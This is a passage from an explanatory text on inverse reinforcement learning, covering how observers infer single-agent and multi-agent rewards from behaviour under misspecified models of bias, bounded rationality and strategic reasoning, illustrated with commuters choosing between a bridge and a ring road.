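A second road layout removes most of the ambiguity that potential shaping causes, but it can't distinguish the reversed driver from the original, because both make the same choices on every layout. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to a machine that has to act for someone without knowing their reward. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward for which its *regret*, the value lost compared with the best policy, is at least half of the largest possible regret.

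### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

These explanations look contrived, and scientists normally prefer simple theories to contrived ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together.

First, no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy and takes only a few more lines of code. Second, each of the three contrived pairs can be built from the policy in a few more lines. The contrived pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both signs also takes very little code, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

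The argument depends on the programming language, because the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a language in which these basic operations are short. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones still doesn't favour the sensible explanation.

They also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the contrived ones, because they contain information about the size of each bias. For example, in one experiment irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include such details and separate them from the shopper's tastes. The support for this conjecture is informal, but even if it is false, choosing the simplest explanation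 cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite.

This does less harm to forecasting than to acting on someone's behalf. Every pair that fits the complete policy predicts the same behaviour, and the pairs differ only in whether that behaviour is good for the driver. A forecaster can therefore use the reversed driver without losing accuracy, but a planner who did so would make everyone late. However, nobody has records of a complete policy, and explanations that match on the recorded part can still make different predictions about the rest, as they did for the five-leg trip.

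### Assumptions that can be defended

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that cannot be derived from behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, so this is less discouraging than it may sound.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out the odds. Perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Most people would settle the question by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, because they assume she can at least tell which of two known hands is better.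 If Alice were a program, one could also look for the answer in its code, but only by assuming that a variable named "probability of winning" means what its name suggests.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tested whether people make similar judgements about short-sightedness. They showed 50 people several episodes in which someone walked to a place to eat. The person chose a doughnut shop more often than a vegetarian café, but most subjects inferred that the person preferred the café. A computer model that inferred preferences and planning biases together gave the same result. This agreement suggests that people share assumptions that a program could use, though it doesn't prove that the subjects were right.

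A second way to learn about errors is to watch people in tasks whose payoffs are known. Suppose a researcher gives the short-sighted driver a small bonus for taking the ring road, paid sometimes at the fork and sometimes one leg later. The later bonus shifts the log-odds half as much as the immediate one. This ratio is the discount factor, and the researcher can find it without knowing how many minutes the money is worth. The experiment also rules out the driver who wants the opposite of everything, if we assume that people would rather have money than not.

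That is a normative assumption, but few people would dispute it. It is riskier to assume that the same planner applies in the experiment and on the road, since people may discount money differently from minutes, or pay more attention when someone is watching. Learning the planner from data has also proved hard. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical challenges in 2019 when they tried to learn the error model and the reward in two separate steps.

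### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

No error model will be exactly right, so it matters which mistakes an observer can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who has unlimited data from one environment but assumes the wrong error model. The observer finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under that model. They asked whether this reward has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it also ranks all other policies correctly.

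| What the observer gets wrong | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| The precision λ | The ranking of all policies |
| The form of the noise, if the best action is still the most common one in every state | The best policies |
| The discount factor | Neither, in general |
| The dynamics | Neither, in general |

A wrong λ only rescales the inferred rewards, which is harmless here but matters once the observer adds a known cost. The first row also requires the true λ to be the same in every state. If the driver is half asleep at the first junction and alert at the second, the observer will underestimate how strong the driver's preferences are at the first compared with those at the second.

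The second row applies to observers who treat noise as mistakes and assume that the driver plans as if all later choices will be perfect. The noise can then take almost any form, as long as the driver takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. The short-sighted driver doesn't meet the second condition, because they take the slower route on 60% of mornings. An observer who assumes that the driver never makes mistakes has no such protection against any kind of error.

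In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If either the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

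A small error in the assumed model can matter because large rewards can almost cancel. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.90. One route has a first leg worth −90 minutes and a second leg worth +100, and the other route is worth 0. The true value of the first route is −90 + 0.91 × 100 = 1 minute, but the observer calculates 0. If the loss on the first leg were slightly larger, the observer would rank the routes in the wrong order. An error in the assumed dynamics can have the same effect. Suppose a clear bridge is worth 1 and a jammed one −9. If the observer assumes the bridge jams one morning in ten, the average reward is 0, but if it really jams one morning in five, the average is −1.

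In these examples, the danger is small when the possible rewards are limited. If every leg is worth between −20 and 20 minutes, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of a two-leg route by at most 0.2 minutes. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the possible rewards to rule out the bad cases, but they warn that the limits must not exclude the true reward.

They also proved that two almost identical policies can come from rewards that are far apart. For example, a driver who prefers the bridge by one second takes it on 50.1% of mornings, and a driver who prefers the ring road by one second takes the bridge on 49.9%. Their rewards are 1 apart, the maximum distance, because the measure ignores the size of a preference. Confusing these two drivers makes almost no difference at this fork, but it could matter in a larger group if the preference grows with the number of cars.

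Skalse and Abate proved that, even with a correct error model, a reward inferred in one environment can rank policies in completely the wrong order in another that differs only slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for such cases depends on a limit on the size of rewards.

### How much damage ordinary errors do

These theorems concern the worst case. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies both the worst case and more ordinary ones. In its worst case, the person's behaviour differs only slightly from the assumed model, but the inferred reward can be very wrong because the differences fall on exactly the actions that the observer happens to record. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since it requires a bias tailored to the data.

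For more natural errors they proved a reassuring bound. Let θ be the numbers that define the true reward and θ̂ the observer's estimate of them. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average divergence between the person's actual policy and the assumed one, in the states the person visits. The constant c measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Improving the model of the person lowers D, which tightens the limit on the error in the reward.

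The bound requires choices to respond to rewards in an orderly way. For instance, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must never lead them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. They also assume that unlimited data would determine the reward uniquely, so they set aside the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate exploit.

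Hong and colleagues also bounded D for a short-sighted person. D is at most 2|A|R|γ̂ − γ| / [(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ)], where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and γ̂ and γ are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 50, whereas the divergence between always taking the same action and picking among the five at random is only 1.6. D therefore vanishes as the two factors converge, but the bound is too loose to predict how large D will be.

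Experiments give a better idea of the size of the problem. In the first, a simulated person moved through a grid in which 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Reaching the goal earned an unknown reward greater than 1, stopping at a waypoint earned 1, and lava squares trapped anyone who entered them. The person either was short-sighted, and so too likely to stop at the waypoint, or underestimated how often moves went wrong, and so was too willing to risk the lava. The observer assumed that the person followed a logit choice model with neither bias. In three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the person's actual policy and the one the observer assumed.

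The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing and trained a program to imitate them as a group. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues then gave the observer a series of models of the player, ranging from a nearly perfect pilot to the trained imitation. The inferred position was more accurate the closer the model came to the real players, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

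The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible. The observer in these experiments had to infer only a single number, so there could be no large rewards that cancel. Such rewards are possible in Skalse and Abate's setting, which allows a separate reward for every transition. Hong and colleagues also measured only the error in the reward itself, not how well the reward worked in a new environment, and they note that some environments would amplify even a small error. For anyone studying a larger group, their results support using a reward with few unknowns and an error model checked against real people, but they don't show that the reward will transfer.

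Even ordinary errors can make inference much less accurate. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various irrationalities, in random environments and in a driving task. When the observer knew which irrationality applied, inference sometimes worked better than it would have with a rational person. When the observer assumed logit choice instead, the results were much worse, and knowing the right model mattered far more than which irrationality the person had.

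### Modelling biases and limited thinking

A richer error model replaces a mistaken assumption with parameters to estimate, such as a short-sighted driver's discount factor. If someone has false beliefs, the parameters describe the dynamics as that person imagines them, which could mean estimating a separate probability for every state and action.

Some biases require a different formula, not just a new parameter value. Behavioural scientists have found that people often discount *hyperbolically*, so that a reward t steps away keeps a fraction 1/(1 + kt) of its value. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at the café is worth 10. When the doughnut is three steps away and the café five, the doughnut is worth 1.5 and the meal 1.7, so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth only 3.3, so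 the person goes in. An observer who sees only the purchases concludes that the person prefers doughnuts. To infer the preference for the café, the observer has to estimate k and whether the person foresees the temptation. The person's choices of route help with both, because someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

People also run out of time to think. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that an agent plans with an algorithm that improves its answer step by step and stops when a budget runs out. The observer doesn't see the budget k and has to average over it:

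P(a | s) = Σ_k P(k) P(a | s, R, k)

The observer must estimate the reward and how common each budget is, and must also guess which algorithm the agent uses. But the model then predicts where mistakes will happen. An agent with a small budget chooses well when a few steps of thought are enough and badly when the problem needs many. Under logit noise, the chance of a mistake depends on the difference in value between the options, however hard that difference is to work out.

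Jacob and colleagues tested this by inferring where people were going from their routes, inferring what speakers meant from their words, and predicting moves in human chess games. Their model did at least as well as logit models. The inferred budgets correlated with player skill and task difficulty, which suggests that the budget measures something real. But it also means that a budget estimated in an easy task may not hold in a harder one, such as anticipating a larger group.

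### Agents who are still learning

All of these models treat the person's policy as fixed, but a driver who has just moved to a city is still learning how long each road takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who sees such a learner's actions but not the reward the learner sees after each one. How much the observer can infer depends on how the learner learns.

The first type of learner is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero over time. If the observer assumes that the learner's latest action is the best one, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1. But the observer may never learn more than which action is best. A film viewer who watches only thrillers from the first evening may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or may like all genres equally. The viewer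 has zero regret in either case, and the observer cannot predict what they will watch if the thrillers run out.

The second type of learner makes logit choices based on its current estimates, which become accurate over time. It still takes worse actions occasionally, and how often it takes them shows how much worse they are. The observer counts all the actions so far and converts their frequencies into rewards, as for a driver who has finished learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's error has two parts, one from the randomness of the choices and one from the learner's early misjudgements. If the sum of the learner's errors over the first t rounds grows like √t, both parts shrink roughly like 1/√t, so halving the observer's error takes about four times as many observations. The observer's error is larger if the learner takes some actions very rarely.

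Suppose a newcomer has λ = 0.2 and the ring road is 5 minutes better than the bridge. The newcomer doesn't know this for the first 50 mornings and takes each road half the time, then takes the bridge on 27% of mornings. From the overall frequency, an observer would infer a preference of only 2.3 minutes after 100 mornings and 4.7 after 1,000. Ignoring the first 50 mornings would remove the bias straight away, but on day 100 it would leave only half the data, with a standard error of 1.6 minutes, and the observer would have to know when the learning ended.

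These results assume that the observer knows λ, and they do not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that their logit learner eventually estimates every value perfectly, which a boundedly rational person may never do.

When an office grows from three drivers to thirty, the experienced drivers become learners again, because none of them has seen that much traffic before. Records from the first few weeks may therefore make their preferences look weaker than they are.

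## Inferring rewards when agents respond to one another

Suppose two colleagues drive to the same office, and every morning each chooses between the bridge and the ring road without seeing the other's choice. A driver who has the bridge to herself arrives 10 minutes sooner than by the ring road. If both take the bridge, each finds the crossing c minutes worse. The observer knows the 10 minutes from a map and wants to infer c. In the records, each driver takes the bridge on 70% of mornings, and the precision λ is again 0.2 per minute.

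An observer who studies each driver separately divides the log-odds of crossing, 0.85, by λ and concludes that the bridge is worth 4.2 minutes more than the ring road. This estimate is correct on average, as long as the colleague crosses 70% of the time. Then roadworks slow the bridge by 5 minutes. The observer subtracts 5 from 4.2 and predicts that each driver will cross on 46% of mornings. But the roadworks also deter the colleague, which leaves the bridge emptier and draws some of the traffic back. If both drivers anticipate each other correctly, each ends up crossing on 53% of mornings.

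The single-agent method misses this second effect because it treats the other driver as part of the environment. To include it, the observer needs to know c, which requires assuming what each driver expects the other to do, because the records contain only their choices.

### One set of frequencies, several payoffs

The table shows a driver's payoff in minutes, with the ring road counted as zero.

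| | Other driver takes the bridge | Other driver takes the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 10 − c | 10 |
| Take the ring road | 0 | 0 |

A driver who expects the other driver to cross with probability q values the bridge at 10 − qc. Both q and the rule for turning 10 − qc into a choice depend on how we assume drivers anticipate each other.

In a Nash equilibrium, a driver who sometimes takes each road must be indifferent between them. So 10 − 0.7c = 0, and c is 14.3 minutes. The 0.7 is the other driver's frequency. Under this assumption, we can't infer a driver's payoffs from her own frequency, because any mixture is equally good for her when she is indifferent.

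In a logit QRE the driver also expects the other driver to cross 70% of the time, but we now infer from her 70% chance of crossing that she finds the bridge 4.2 minutes better. So 10 − 0.7c = 4.2, and c is 8.2.

The third assumption is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In the *quantal level-k* model, level-0 agents follow some simple rule, which here is tossing a coin. Level-1 agents respond to level-0 agents by the logit rule, level-2 agents respond to level-1 agents, and so on. If both drivers are at level 1, then 10 − 0.5c = 4.2 and c is 11.5. If both are at level 2, two values of c fit. One is 7.4. The other is 37, for drivers who would hate to share the bridge but expect the colleague to stay away for the same reason. (They are wrong, and meet there on about half of all mornings.)

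| Assumption | Inferred c, in minutes | Predicted crossings after the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 14.3 | 35% |
| Logit QRE | 8.2 | 53% |
| Both drivers at level 1 | 11.5 | 46% |
| Both drivers at level 2 | 7.4 | 54% |
| Both drivers at level 2, other solution | 37 | 63% |

All five rows fit the original records perfectly. The level-1 forecast matches the single-agent one because a level-1 driver always expects the same behaviour from the colleague. Observations during the roadworks would soon show whether the Nash row is right, but it would take around 10,000 mornings to distinguish the QRE from the level-2 drivers with c = 7.4.

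The assumptions also differ in what else the observer has to know. Assuming Nash equilibrium doesn't require the precision λ, but it often reveals very little about payoffs. If both drivers always crossed, the observer would learn only that c is at most 10. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, point out that any behaviour is a Nash equilibrium if every outcome has a payoff of zero, so they restrict the search to payoff functions of a given form. The QRE calculation needs λ, because any c from 0 up to 14.3 fits if λ is unknown. For level-k, the observer needs λ, the drivers' levels and a rule for level 0.

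### What would count against QRE

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) has often fit behaviour in laboratory games well, but part of this success may come from its flexibility. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008 that if the noise can have any distribution, QRE can fit any choice frequencies in any single game.

To see why, suppose each of the two drivers has a private preference for the ring road that varies from morning to morning, and crosses the bridge when 10 − 0.7c is larger than that preference. The probability of crossing is then F(10 − 0.7c), where F is the cumulative distribution of the preference. If c = 30, the bridge is 11 minutes worse on average. The drivers will still cross 70% of the time if, on 70% of mornings, they have private reasons worth more than 11 minutes to prefer the bridge. For any c, some F gives a 70% crossing rate, so observing that rate doesn't rule out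 any value of c.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had answered an earlier version of this objection in 2005 by restricting the noise. In their *regular* QRE, raising an action's expected payoff must make it more likely to be chosen, and better actions must be chosen more often than worse ones. Choice probabilities must also change smoothly and never reach zero. The logit rule meets all of these conditions. The drivers cross the bridge more often than not, so in a regular QRE crossing must be better on average. This requires c to be below 14.3, which rules out the explanation with c = 30.

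The noise also has to stay the same from one game to the next. If F is fixed and other people on the bridge never make it more appealing, the roadworks must reduce crossings, whatever the shape of F. If crossings rose instead, the bridge would be both slower and more crowded, and a fixed F could not make people choose it more often. The logit rule with a fixed λ is even easier to refute because it predicts an exact percentage.

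To predict how a larger group will behave, a forecaster has to carry over the noise estimated from smaller groups along with the payoffs, and the assumption that the noise stays the same could be wrong. Estimating the noise anew for each group size will always give a good fit, but it gives no prediction for a size nobody has observed.

### Multi-agent adversarial IRL, step by step

The two-driver game has one unknown and no later steps. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) developed a method for tasks with many steps, continuous positions and unknown dynamics. They rejected Nash equilibrium because it assumes that agents always take their best action. QRE allows for mistakes, but it defines the agents' policies only as the solution to a set of equations, which makes it hard to compute how likely the demonstrations are under a candidate reward.

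Their replacement is the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*. Start with any combination of actions. The first agent redraws its action by the logit rule while the others' actions stay fixed, then the second agent does the same, and so on in rotation:

P(a_i | a_−i) = exp(λ r_i(a_i, a_−i)) / Σ_b exp(λ r_i(b, a_−i))

Here a_−i denotes the actions of every agent except i. Over many rounds, the share of time the agents spend on each combination of actions converges, and these shares are the equilibrium. For a task with several steps, the construction works backwards from the last step, with Q in place of r.

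A driver in this equilibrium responds to what her colleague is doing that morning, rather than to how often the colleague crosses, as in a QRE. With c = 8.2, she crosses 88% of the time when the colleague stays away and 59% when the colleague crosses. Each driver then crosses on 68% of mornings, close to the 70% under QRE, but they meet on the bridge on only 40% of mornings instead of 49%.

The next step is to fit the rewards. The probability of a whole combination of actions still has no convenient formula, so Yu and colleagues replace it with a *pseudolikelihood*, the product of the probabilities of each agent's action given what the others did. They prove that with unlimited demonstrations from this equilibrium, maximising the pseudolikelihood gives the same rewards as maximising the true likelihood.

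For the two drivers, this means sorting the records by what the colleague did. The log-odds of 88% and 59%, divided by λ, are 10 and 1.8 minutes. The difference is c, which the observer can now find without the map. But the same calculation fails for the drivers described at the start, who choose without seeing each other. The colleague's route doesn't affect how often such a driver crosses, so the observer would conclude that c is zero. The assumption can therefore badly mislead an observer unless the agents can watch each other and adjust.

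In longer tasks, even the pseudolikelihood contains a sum over every possible course of events. Yu and colleagues approximate it by training two models for each agent. One is a policy q_i, which produces behaviour. The other is a *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrations and not from q_i:

D_i = exp(f_i) / [exp(f_i) + q_i(a_i | s)]

Training alternates between adjusting f_i to make these estimates more accurate and adjusting q_i to increase log D_i − log(1 − D_i), which equals f_i − log q_i.

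Suppose a demonstrator crosses the bridge 70% of the time and takes the ring road otherwise, ignoring the future and the other driver. If q starts at 50% for each road, the best discriminator outputs 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.58 for the bridge and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.38 for the ring road. The policy's reward is then log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for the bridge and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for the ring road, so training makes it cross more often. Once q reaches 70% for the bridge, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both roads and the policy stops changing. But f is still log 0.7 for the bridge and log 0.3 for the ring road, so it still shows the demonstrator's preference. MA-GAIL, an earlier method for imitating several agents, uses a discriminator without this structure, so after training its output is 0.5 everywhere and contains no reward.

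The last step deals with potential shaping, the ambiguity that remains after observing one driver's choices on a single road layout. Yu and colleagues write f as g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s) and keep only g as the reward. In the published procedure, g depends on the state and the agent's own action, so the other agents can affect this reward only through the state, for example through their positions.

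### From three agents to sixteen

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simple simulated tasks with two or three agents. The demonstrators were programs trained on known rewards, and the method received 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In one task, three agents had to reach three landmarks. The learned policies scored −47.5 on average, compared with −43.2 for the demonstrators, −52.8 for MA-GAIL and −391 for random actions. In another, one agent tried to reach a target while a second tried to keep it away. The correlation between the learned and true rewards in this task averaged 0.69, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL.

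Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, tested their method with up to 16 agents. Half were rovers that could move, and half were towers that knew where their rover should go and could send it messages. The method reused old data and let the agents share part of a neural network. They also tested the rewards more directly, by training new agents on them from scratch and comparing their scores with the demonstrators'. By this measure their method beat Yu and colleagues' with 8, 12 and 16 agents, although the scores fell as the number of agents grew. They learned new rewards for each group size from demonstrations by a group of that size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward learned with 8 agents works for 16.

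Jeon and colleagues could not reproduce the high correlations that Yu and colleagues had reported, possibly because they implemented the method differently. They also found that rewards with a low correlation to the true ones can still lead new agents to behave like the demonstrators. This is good enough for imitation in the same game, but it is a concern for transfer, because it makes matching the demonstrators' behaviour poor evidence that the reward is right.

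### Rewards that work only with the old partners

In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues reduced a problem with N agents to N single-agent problems. This makes the computation much easier and still yields rewards that explain the behaviour as rational. But optimising these rewards in games with different players from the original ones often produced undesirable behaviour.

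The same thing happens with the bridge. A reward of 4.2 minutes for crossing, whatever the colleague does, fits the 70% exactly. But if c is 8.2 and someone else replaces the colleague, the remaining driver crosses on 88% of mornings if the replacement never crosses and on 59% if the replacement always does. The fitted reward predicts 70% in both cases.

Fu and colleagues also studied when the rewards can be determined. They learned rewards in auctions that did generalise to new settings. Auctions may be a favourable case because economists know roughly how a bidder's payoff depends on the other bidders. For example, in most auctions a losing bidder pays nothing, and the winner gets the item's value minus the price.

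Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, also reduce the problem to one agent at a time, but they keep track of the averaging over the others. Their method, MAMQL, learns for each agent

Q̄_i(s, a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i | s) Q_i(s, a_i, a_−i)

where the sum runs over everything the others might do and π_−i gives the probabilities. Each agent then chooses by the logit rule applied to Q̄_i, as in a QRE. Because Q̄_i depends on only one agent's action, existing single-agent methods can learn it, with no discriminator to train.

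The method was tested on three simulated tasks. In the first, two agents collected gems, some of which they could only pick up together. In the second, two cooks made onion soup in the game Overcooked. In the third, four cars crossed an intersection, with a reward for arriving and a larger penalty for crashing. The table shows the average reward the learned policies earned.

| Method | Gems (2 agents) | Overcooked (2 agents) | Intersection (4 agents) |
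|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Single-agent method with everyone's actions as input | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Single-agent method for each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

Haynam and colleagues also report that MAMQL's rewards were between 3 and 300 times closer to the true ones than those of the other methods, measured by squared error. The adversarial method does much worse here than in Yu and colleagues' own tests, where it came close to the demonstrators' performance. This may be partly because the method is hard to tune, and the three tasks here are also more complicated. Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that simulated demonstrators lack the biases of real people.

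MAMQL recovers each agent's reward only as an average over what the others do. To get a reward for every combination of actions, Haynam and colleagues fit a function with the right averages and add a penalty that favours some functions over others. For the bridge, the average is 10 − 0.7c = 4.2. Without the map, the observer would have one equation with two unknowns, and the estimated effect of crowding would depend on the penalty. A forecaster needs to know that effect when the colleague's habits change.

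### Why equilibrium behaviour reveals only averages

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for all the rewards that are compatible with an equilibrium. In their example game, two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. Each hunter gets 3 if they both hunt stag, 1 if they both hunt hare, and 0 otherwise.

If the observer sees both hunters always choose stag and assumes a Nash equilibrium, they can conclude only that stag is at least as good as hare when the partner hunts stag. The payoffs when the partner hunts hare could be anything. In one game that fits their choices, stag is always the better choice, so the equilibrium where both hunt hare disappears. In another, two hare hunters lose 10 each, and there are new equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hare. An observer who picked the wrong game would misjudge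 what happens when one of the hunters changes.

Noisy choices reveal more. Let the hunters have the same payoffs but precisions of 0.5 and 1. In the QRE they choose stag 78% and 89% of the time. Let x be the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare. Dividing each hunter's log-odds by the precision gives

0.89x − 0.11y = 2.53
0.78x − 0.22y = 2.09

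so x is about 3 and y about 1, as in the true game. This works because each hunter faces a partner with different habits, much as a second road layout helped with a single driver. If the precisions were equal, both hunters would behave alike and the two equations would be the same. The observer also has to know both precisions and be sure that the hunters want the same things.

In general, Freihaut and Ramponi show that a two-player QRE determines only the average

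Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b)

where ν is the other player's policy, and even this average is subject to the single-agent ambiguities. If each player has five actions, there are 25 payoffs per player in each state but only four independent frequencies. Assuming that the players have symmetric or opposite interests doesn't close the gap.

Freihaut and Ramponi do find a case where the rewards are identified up to a constant. The game has to be zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and the reward must split into a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. Such a split would be a strange assumption for drivers, because the colleague's crossing would have to reduce my reward by the same amount whether I was on the bridge or on the ring road, which rules out congestion.

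They also bound the number of samples an observer needs when sampling every combination of actions equally often. The bound grows with the number of combinations. If each driver chooses between two roads, there are 8 combinations for three drivers and more than a billion for thirty. For a QRE, the bound also contains the factor 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16. These bounds cover the worst case for rewards of any form, and a reward with few unknowns should need far less data.

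One of their arguments for QRE is that it gives each game a single equilibrium. This is true of zero-sum games but not of games in general. In the stag hunt, if both hunters have a precision of 4, there is one logit QRE in which they choose stag 3% of the time and another in which they almost always choose it. The equations for x and y still hold, because they use the frequencies the observer saw. But a forecaster would have to say which equilibrium the hunters will reach.

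*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for identifying the weights in zero-sum games whose payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. Both players' choices provide information about the same weights. If one player has m actions and the other n, a QRE gives m + n − 2 linear equations, and the weights are identified exactly when these equations have rank d. With five actions per player, at most eight weights can therefore be identified.

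Their method estimates the choice frequencies and then finds the weights by least squares. Halving the error in the payoffs takes about four times as many observed games. If the rank is too low, the method returns the whole set of weights that fit. The precision must be known in advance, as with the hunters. Liao and colleagues extend the approach to games with several steps and mention drivers choosing routes in traffic as an application. But drivers who share a bridge all lose from a jam, so their game is not zero-sum and the condition doesn't apply without changes.

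### Estimating how far people reason

Level-k models have an extra unknown, because people may reason to different depths. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) estimates each person's level together with the reward. It uses recordings of real traffic in which one car has to merge into a lane that another car occupies. Level-0 drivers treat the other car as a stationary object. The reward is a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety.

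The method starts with a guess at the weights and computes how a driver at each level would behave. It then goes through a recording and updates the probability of each level k after every action:

P(k | actions up to t) ∝ π_k(a_t | s_t) × P(k | actions up to t − 1)

where π_k is the policy of a level-k driver. Next it adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more likely, averaged over the levels, and repeats the whole procedure until the weights settle.

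Tian and colleagues trained the model on 30 merges and tested it on 15 others. They compared it with a model in which everyone is at level 1 and with a leader–follower model, in which each driver responds to the other's actual path as if they knew it in advance.

| Model | Decisions to yield or not that it reproduced | Average distance from the real paths |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated levels | 93% | 10.86 |
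| Everyone at level 1 | 73% | 17.38 |
| Leader and follower | 60% | 24.02 |

The percentages are rough because there were so few test merges, but the gaps are large. The inferred rewards differed too. With estimated levels, the driver who had to merge balanced all three aims, and the driver with right of way cared mostly about progress and comfort. With every driver fixed at level 1, both seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. So the problem from the two-driver game also appears in real traffic, where the same recordings lead to different inferred preferences depending on how the observer thinks drivers anticipate each other.

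Simulations, unlike real recordings, can show whether the inferred levels are correct. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) simulates two people, each at level 1 or level 2, leaving a room by different doors. When the agents judged probabilities correctly, two at level 1 tended to collide because each expected the other to give way, while a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent got past each other most smoothly. When the agents misjudged probabilities in a way that psychologists have documented, pairs of level-1 agents became more cautious and succeeded more often, while the other pairings did worse. From 100 demonstrations by agents with this bias, the method identified one agent's level correctly 86% of the time and the other's 92%. The rewards it inferred had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a leader–follower method that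 ignored both limited reasoning and attitudes to risk. The two-driver game could not separate level from reward because it offered only one situation, whereas these agents met in many positions with the same preferences. They also followed the assumed model exactly, which real people would not.

None of these comparisons included QRE, so they don't show that limited reasoning is the better assumption. The direct evidence is a finding by Wright and Leyton-Brown, reported by Tian and colleagues, that models of limited reasoning predict people's choices better than QRE in games where everyone moves at once. This favours level-k for people who meet in a new situation. It is weaker evidence about commuters, who can learn each other's habits over hundreds of mornings.

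Both QRE and level-k, as used here, also assume that the agents know each other's payoffs. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, drop this assumption for people working in a team. Each member infers the others' goals by watching them and adapts along the way, and the observer has to infer the rewards while the members' beliefs about each other are still changing. An office that has just hired 27 more drivers may be closer to this case than to the ones QRE and level-k describe.

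## How payoffs depend on other agents and extend to more of them

Suppose an observer has worked out the payoffs of two drivers from the same office who can each take a bridge or the ring road. Crossing the bridge alone is 10 minutes better than taking the ring road, and crossing together is 8.2 minutes worse than crossing alone. If a third driver joins the office, the observer also needs the payoff for crossing with two colleagues, which the records don't cover. Compared with the ring road, that payoff is −6.4 minutes if every additional car adds the same delay, and 1.8 minutes if all that matters is whether the bridge is shared. More data on the original pair would not help, so the observer has to assume a form for the payoff. In a much larger group, this assumption can matter more than any of the estimates.

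### Ways to write the payoff

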